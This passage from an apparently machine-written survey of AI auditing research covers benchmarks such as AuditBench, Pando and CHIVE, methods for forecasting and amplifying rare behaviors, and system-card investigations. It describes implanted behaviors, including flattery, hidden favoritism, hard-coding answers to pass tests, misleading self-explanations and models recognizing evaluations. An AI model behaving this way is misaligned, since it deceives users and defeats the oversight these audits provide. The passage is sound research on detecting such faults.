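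Both tools could in principle help an investigator find a rare bug without first finding one of the few inputs that trigger it. This would work if a model's activations reveal a behavior even when the behavior isn't occurring. In the secret-word test, the oracle sometimes found the secret even though the prompts didn't mention it.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, is a large auditing game with AI investigators. They implanted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Some behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most replies. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another is skeptical of AI regulation when someone mentions specific laws.

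For each behavior, some models learned from conversations that demonstrated it and others from invented documents that described it. Each kind comes in an easier version and a harder one that admits to the behavior less readily. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that there was a behavior to find, as were the people who looked for planted triggers in Casper and colleagues' image classifier. The agent could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. The table shows some of the results.

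| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behavior | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| Text completion, many prompts | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Supplying the start of the reply, many prompts | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant. In all three, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone. The improvement therefore came from trying many more inputs, not from explaining the model's behavior.

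Five tools read or altered the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it writes. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the model into the words they would predict. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models trained on documents, but changed it by less than one point on the easier models trained on demonstrations. On the harder versions, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools.

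The best tool also depended heavily on how the model had learned its behavior. Text completion with many prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four sets are the same size, so its rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been only about 31%. It may work well on document-trained models because continuing raw text leads them to reproduce something like their training documents.

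### Frequent behaviors and narrow triggers

Chat alone reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. These behaviors occur in ordinary replies, so an investigator needs only a few conversations to notice them. They correspond to the obvious artifacts in the older studies, and finding them is little evidence of what a tool adds beyond chat.

The favoritism toward Anthropic researchers is closer to a rare bug. The model behaves normally with everyone else, so the investigator rarely found the problem by chatting, and none of the tools for reading or altering the model's internals helped. But when a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded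 in 15 of 16 runs on the easier model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations.

The rule that a person needs about 3/p random cases doesn't apply directly here, because the investigator chooses the inputs. Its chance of finding the behavior depends on how many of its messages contain the trigger, and so on whether it comes up with the trigger at all. Here the investigator got the idea from the generated user messages. A model that had acquired the same favoritism from a few unusual examples in a huge training set might not generate such messages as readily.

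Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, an easier model trained on documents to be skeptical of AI regulation. The investigator found the behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the many-prompt tools led to 15 each.

These success rates don't account for false alarms. Every model had a behavior to find, and the scoring didn't penalize the nine wrong guesses in a successful run. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two benign ones. But the saboteurs acted openly, and two benign models are too few to measure the false alarm rate. Auditors who wrongly flagged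 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested each tool without an investigator, by giving its output directly to a language model. In one test, this model guessed the behavior from the output. In the other, it knew the behavior and judged whether the output was strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't raise the investigator's success rate.

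One reason is that the investigator often ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract the investigator. The automated test conversations came from Petri, which works from prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognized a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. After reading the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and it often pursued ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the implanted behavior. Steering models toward honesty made them report faults they didn't have, which led to more false leads.

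Recognizing the right explanation is easier than thinking of it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The autoencoder gave the investigator a good clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

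The tests without an investigator resemble Cardozo and colleagues' experiment, in which a trained classifier could recognize faulty image models from heat maps that would look normal to a person. In both cases, the evidence was there, but the user couldn't be relied on to interpret it. AuditBench used only one investigator model, so more capable agents may interpret the evidence better.

### A bug that nobody planted

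Sheshadri and colleagues also found an accidental bug in their own models. They had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the investigations and look for strange behavior that hadn't been implanted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under investigation continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message.

The cause was one type of training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. On a set of test prompts, the share of the worst model's responses with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

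Researchers found a natural bug, identified its cause and measured the effect of fixing it, which few of the studies of older models did. But they found it by reading conversations, without any explanation of the model's internals. The bug was also common, and a routine check of who had written each message would have caught it before training.

The search also flagged other odd behaviors, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce them. The behaviors occurred less than 1% of the time in about 17,000 new samples, and the researchers suggested that they might be random lapses. That may be right, but a rare bug could also occur this infrequently.

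### Traces of narrow training

The complaint that the bugs are too easy takes a new form with language models. Researchers usually implant a behavior by training a finished model on a small set of examples about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this training changes the model's activations even on unrelated text.

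They ran 33 model organisms, and the original models they came from, on 10,000 random texts. For each of the first five positions in a text, they calculated

δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training).

They then converted δ into words, or added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary". A model trained to express a love of cats produced "cat" and "kitty", although its training data contained only number sequences.

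An AI investigator with these results identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it could only chat with the models and ask up to 50 questions. It identified enough details to receive a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the results, and for 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by becoming more likely to write about cakes in any context. Adding an equal amount of ordinary text to the training data removed most of the effect, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

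This weakens the hope that tools can reveal a rare behavior from unrelated inputs. They can in model organisms, but possibly only because narrow training leaves traces of its subject in how the model processes any text. A behavior learned from a few examples among millions might leave no trace in unrelated text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether uplift on implanted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

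### The same behavior, implanted in different ways

If narrow training makes a behavior easy to read, a different training method should change the results. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 models from two small language models, using seven training methods to implant three harmless behaviors: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

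A behavior that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed each behavior about equally often. In nearly all cases, the rates were within six percentage points of the reference version. The success of activation oracles, steering and the logit lens still varied widely between versions, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one behavior to another. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, although the researchers checked this for only one behavior.

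The most realistic method included the examples in the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. Activation oracles usually did worse on these models, identifying the behavior 10.8% of the time on average. They averaged 16.3% on models that had learned a behavior by imitating another model's replies, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models.

Adding unrelated data didn't reliably make behaviors harder to find, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had seen. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The strongest results generally required comparison with the original model, which an outside investigator may not have.

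A benchmark that uses only one training method therefore can't show how well a tool works in general. AuditBench's results with two training methods support the same conclusion, but Szablewski and colleagues' result is stronger because they controlled for how often each behavior appears.

### Models that explain themselves well, badly or not at all

A language model can also explain its own answers, and if those explanations are accurate, examining its activations may be unnecessary. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built *Pando* to separate what can be learned from a model's activations from what can be learned from its explanations. Its 720 small models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten attributes. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of those attributes. A third of the models explain their rule accurately when asked, a third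 have no training in explaining it, and a third give a misleading explanation based on the wrong attributes.

An AI investigator saw ten random decisions by a model, along with one tool's output for each. It wrote a rule, and a second AI model used the rule to predict 90 other decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions; guessing would give about 50%. The averages have a margin of error of roughly two points.

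| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Vote among possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

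When the model's explanations were accurate, asking it worked best. When they were inaccurate, only gradients and relevance patching, a related attribution method, helped. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added almost nothing.

Zhong and colleagues then measured what each tool's scores depended on. Whether an attribute was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Another 47% of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which attribute was being scored. The logit lens mostly reflected what the model was reading about rather than what its decision depended on. The autoencoder scores also carried almost no information about the rule.

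The last row of the table shows a simple program that uses no language model. It finds decision trees that fit the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, it did about as well as relevance patching on models with misleading explanations, though it had the advantage of considering only trees when the rule was in fact a tree. Relevance patching was better at identifying which attributes the rule used, with an F1 of 78.4 compared with the program's 68.0 on models without explanations. Identifying the attributes matters more for debugging, because a developer first needs to know that a model relies on the wrong attribute and can work out the exact threshold later.

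An AI coding agent tried 78 ways to improve the investigator over about 25 hours, but the best one made it only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. However, Pando doesn't test rare bugs, because each hidden rule determines every decision and the models output yes 40% to 60% of the time.

### When training damages the model

Implanting a behavior can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their general abilities, with scores on ordinary conversation falling to 85.7% of the original model's. When the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that recovered the most ability. The damage may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando. This is a correlation, but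 it suggests that artificial training can distort a test in either direction.

Wang and colleagues also built models with biases that could plausibly arise in medicine, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator audited 163 of these models. It was most successful with the racial bias and least successful with a bias toward treating young patients aggressively. Without tools for reading model internals, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Such tools helped with the racial bias, but steering made the investigator slightly worse at identifying the age bias.

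These biases are more realistic than a fixation on submarines, but the investigator began each audit with ten answers that already showed the bias, so it didn't have to look for affected cases.

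## Naturally occurring and rare behaviors in language models

Most odd behaviors in language models arise without anyone implanting them, so researchers have no known causes to check explanations against. They can study these behaviors by collecting odd replies to ordinary prompts, then changing each prompt to see whether the oddity goes away. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this with a system called CHIVE and used it to test tools that had helped in auditing games.

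### How CHIVE explains an odd reply

CHIVE first runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3, the investigator writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behavior in a single response. It then tries different edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15, and for each one samples another 30 responses and counts how many still show the behavior. Finally, a judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE discards weakly supported explanations.

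In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses had the error.

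In further edits to test this explanation, the error rate was about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower" and about 20% with "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script made no difference. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. This looks like a natural spurious correlation, since parameters called "max" and "min" are usually the limits of a range. Routine cleaning of the training data would not remove it.

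Another case shows why a model's own account may not be enough. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its written reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it only four times.

CHIVE explains behavior only in terms of the prompt. It doesn't identify the internal computation or training data responsible, and it doesn't repair the model. Renaming the parameters avoids the error in one script, but Gemma will still misread others like it.

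### Three tools that gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a prediction test. Each question is whether a given edit would change the frequency of a given behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. The researchers left out the cases in between.

An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability of a yes. In some runs, it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this tool, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation h in words, and the other tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training minimizes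 the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. A description that captures more of the activation makes a better reconstruction possible.

The table shows results for 1,294 questions about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random "yes" case as more likely than a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
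|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help with questions about Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better instructions and settings. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, since Karvonen led the original work on activation oracles and the other three helped develop natural language autoencoders.

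They suggest that implanted behaviors are easier for these tools because they leave unexpected traces, such as a secret word that appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. The predictor lacks the link between cause and behavior, which the tools rarely supplied. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated this link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior.

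The tools did influence the predictor, Opus. With the natural language autoencoder, it more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In an earlier run, a user had asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

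The test only let the predictor read the model's activations, because changing the activations or the prompt would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This excluded steering. The test also left out attribution methods such as gradients, which did help with the small decision models in Pando. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, since the effects of some edits may be unpredictable.

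A developer who can edit the prompt can run the edited version and see what happens, so they don't need to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the test as a proxy for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being evaluated. Failure on the easier questions suggests failure on these harder ones too, but the two kinds of question may require different information.

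The researchers also trained models to explain their own behavior, using CHIVE's findings as examples. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weaker AI models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Frequent replies to unusual prompts

CHIVE's behaviors are realistic, but they are not rare on the prompts that elicit them. The investigator considers only behaviors that occur in at least 30% of responses. The prediction test requires a 50-point change in frequency, so even eliminating a behavior that occurs 30% of the time would not meet the threshold. The researchers chose these thresholds to limit sampling noise and would like to study less frequent behaviors by sampling more responses.

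A behavior can still be rare because few prompts trigger it. For example, few people ask about a function with misleading parameter names, but Gemma usually gets these questions wrong. CHIVE's evaluation runs covered 4,714 prompts. A random sample of that size would have a 99% chance of including at least one triggering prompt if one in 1,000 prompts triggers the behavior, and a 38% chance if one in 10,000 does. However, each investigation starts from a single prompt and doesn't measure how many other prompts trigger the behavior.

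CHIVE is unsuited to a model that gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary prompt once in 10,000 responses. A sample of 30 responses would almost never contain that answer, and CHIVE would ignore the answer if it appeared.

### Forecasting from near misses

Developers may test a model on 1,000 prompts before releasing it to people who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the risk of a rare behavior across those millions from the test prompts that came closest to producing it. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response shows the behavior. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will probably look safe if the developer samples one response, but it is 1,000 times as likely to produce the behavior as a prompt with a probability of 0.0001%.

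The method converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the line gives 0.01% for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the most dangerous in 1,000. It then predicts about 0.56% for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 2.1% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

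Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make an unsafe model look safe. Across their tests of the most dangerous prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

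Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test with full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

Small probabilities also add up. If each of n prompts receives one response, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

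With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

The method assumes people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular model may receive billions a day. The forecast covers only behaviors the developer has already thought to measure.

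### Amplifying what training changed

Another approach makes rare behaviors more frequent. It comes from a company that develops interpretability tools, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method exaggerates how a round of training changed these scores:

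amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before).

The developer chooses α and generates responses from the amplified logits. The table shows how often three behaviors appeared with and without amplification.

| Model | Behavior | Normal responses | Amplified responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful advice about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
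| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a later training stage | Saying something harmful on request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger | Hostile phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

By the sampling formula, a 95% chance of seeing the harmful marriage advice requires about 30,000 normal responses but only 89 amplified ones. The behavior in the second row is the most interesting because it came from an ordinary stage of training and was not planted. By the end of that stage, the model complied in one of 100 normal responses. Amplification revealed the change early enough for a developer to intervene. However, most of the harmful replies were unkind remarks about a birthday party.

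The method requires access to the model before and after training, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. Goodfire warns that the method can't measure how common a behavior is, because it is designed to exaggerate behaviors. It also doesn't choose the prompts or decide which responses are bad, so it makes a bug more frequent but no easier to recognize. The marriage question was one of eight that earlier research had found especially good at bringing out bad behavior, and a language model checked the responses specifically for harm.

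Later work has applied the idea to implanted behaviors. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* combines similar logit amplification with a method that isolates the main change in a model's weights. Describing how two models differ may not require looking inside them. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved baseline built on a language model performed about as well as a method using sparse autoencoders.

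### Faults that developers found in their own models

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using interpretability tools to investigate several faults that nobody had planted.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. An activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder feature both indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

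This early and persistent signal made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data, perhaps that someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They then found such examples in the data. Explanations of the model's activations had helped to trace a natural fault to its source, as supporters of explanation-based debugging hope they will. But the researchers first noticed the problem by reading responses, and a program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its response would probably have caught the faulty examples before training.

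The cause may also have been guessable. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching to older Claude models and asked each one ten times for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 named the faulty translations within its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times out of ten. The results were similar for three other published cases. A developer would still need to find out which guess was right, but when Karvonen and colleagues tested choosing between hypotheses, they found no benefit from the tools.

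Another case shows that a first explanation can suggest the wrong cause. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised the possibility that it was lying. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence each other and the output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and had relied on that answer. The deception features became active after the model misreported the result, so they may reflect recognition of the discrepancy rather than a plan to deceive.

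The closest case to a search for a rare behavior involved a model's suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic monitored features for this concept during training, and one class of them activated on genuine instances in about one in 1,000 transcripts. Researchers used the features to find several types of training task that provoked the suspicion, including broken or impossible tasks. Monitoring therefore solved the sampling problem, but only because the researchers had already listed the concept. The model also usually expressed its suspicion in writing, so a text search might have found many of the same transcripts.

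Natural language autoencoders may be more useful when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on Opus 4.6's responses in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the autoencoder's output indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, although in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The true rate of awareness is unknown, but the measured rate changed in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test.

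Testing can miss rare bugs, however many prompts a developer tries, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior.

The descriptions need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders often produce made-up details about the text, such as a historical source the text doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighboring words.

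Tools that estimate influence may be better for finding causes than tools that only show what is active. OpenAI compared two ways of selecting sparse autoencoder features in a misaligned model, one based on differences in the features' activity and the other on differences in their estimated contribution to the output. The top 100 features selected by contribution included more that could steer the model's behavior than the top 100 selected by activity. OpenAI also studied a model that sometimes wrongly validated a simulated user's beliefs.

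Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review mechanistic interpretability and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioral tests alone are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception. But they find it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioral tests handle badly.

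### What an automated search costs

Searching for a 0.1% bug requires reading 2,995 explanations, which takes a person about 25 hours. At about $1 to $2 each, the same number of CHIVE investigations would cost about $3,000 to $6,000, or $120 to $240 per hour of reading saved. That is more than many reviewers earn, but each investigation includes several experiments, while the person only glances at each explanation.

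Most of CHIVE's cost comes from testing explanations rather than looking for odd behavior. In its evaluation runs, each investigation cost about $0.96 for experiments, $0.75 for verification and $0.20 for screening. The screening figure spreads the cost of screening all 4,714 prompts over the 1,736 investigations that resulted, so screening cost about $0.07 per prompt. At that rate, screening 2,995 prompts would cost about $220, or $9 for each hour of reading saved. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study. With Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator instead of Opus, successful investigations cost less than a tenth as much.

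Reading a model's internals can take much more compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, let alone in a whole training run. Sparse autoencoders take less compute to run, so a developer could use them to select which transcripts to describe with a natural language autoencoder.

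Automation weakens the objection about cost, but the screening model still has to recognize the bug. At the 30% recognition rate used earlier, a developer would need to screen 9,985 prompts, for about $735. If the screening model never recognized the bug, no number of prompts would be enough. Screening also took more manual work than any other part of CHIVE. With written criteria alone, the investigator flagged behaviors that were uninteresting and too similar, so the researchers repeatedly revised its instructions and gave it a pool of 185 examples. The investigator still receives only prompts and responses, so a right answer reached for a bad reason will usually look normal.

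The investigator can also flag too much. The 1,736 investigations came from more than a third of the prompts, and a bug that affects 0.1% of prompts would account for about five of those investigations. At one minute per report, a developer would need 29 hours to read them all.
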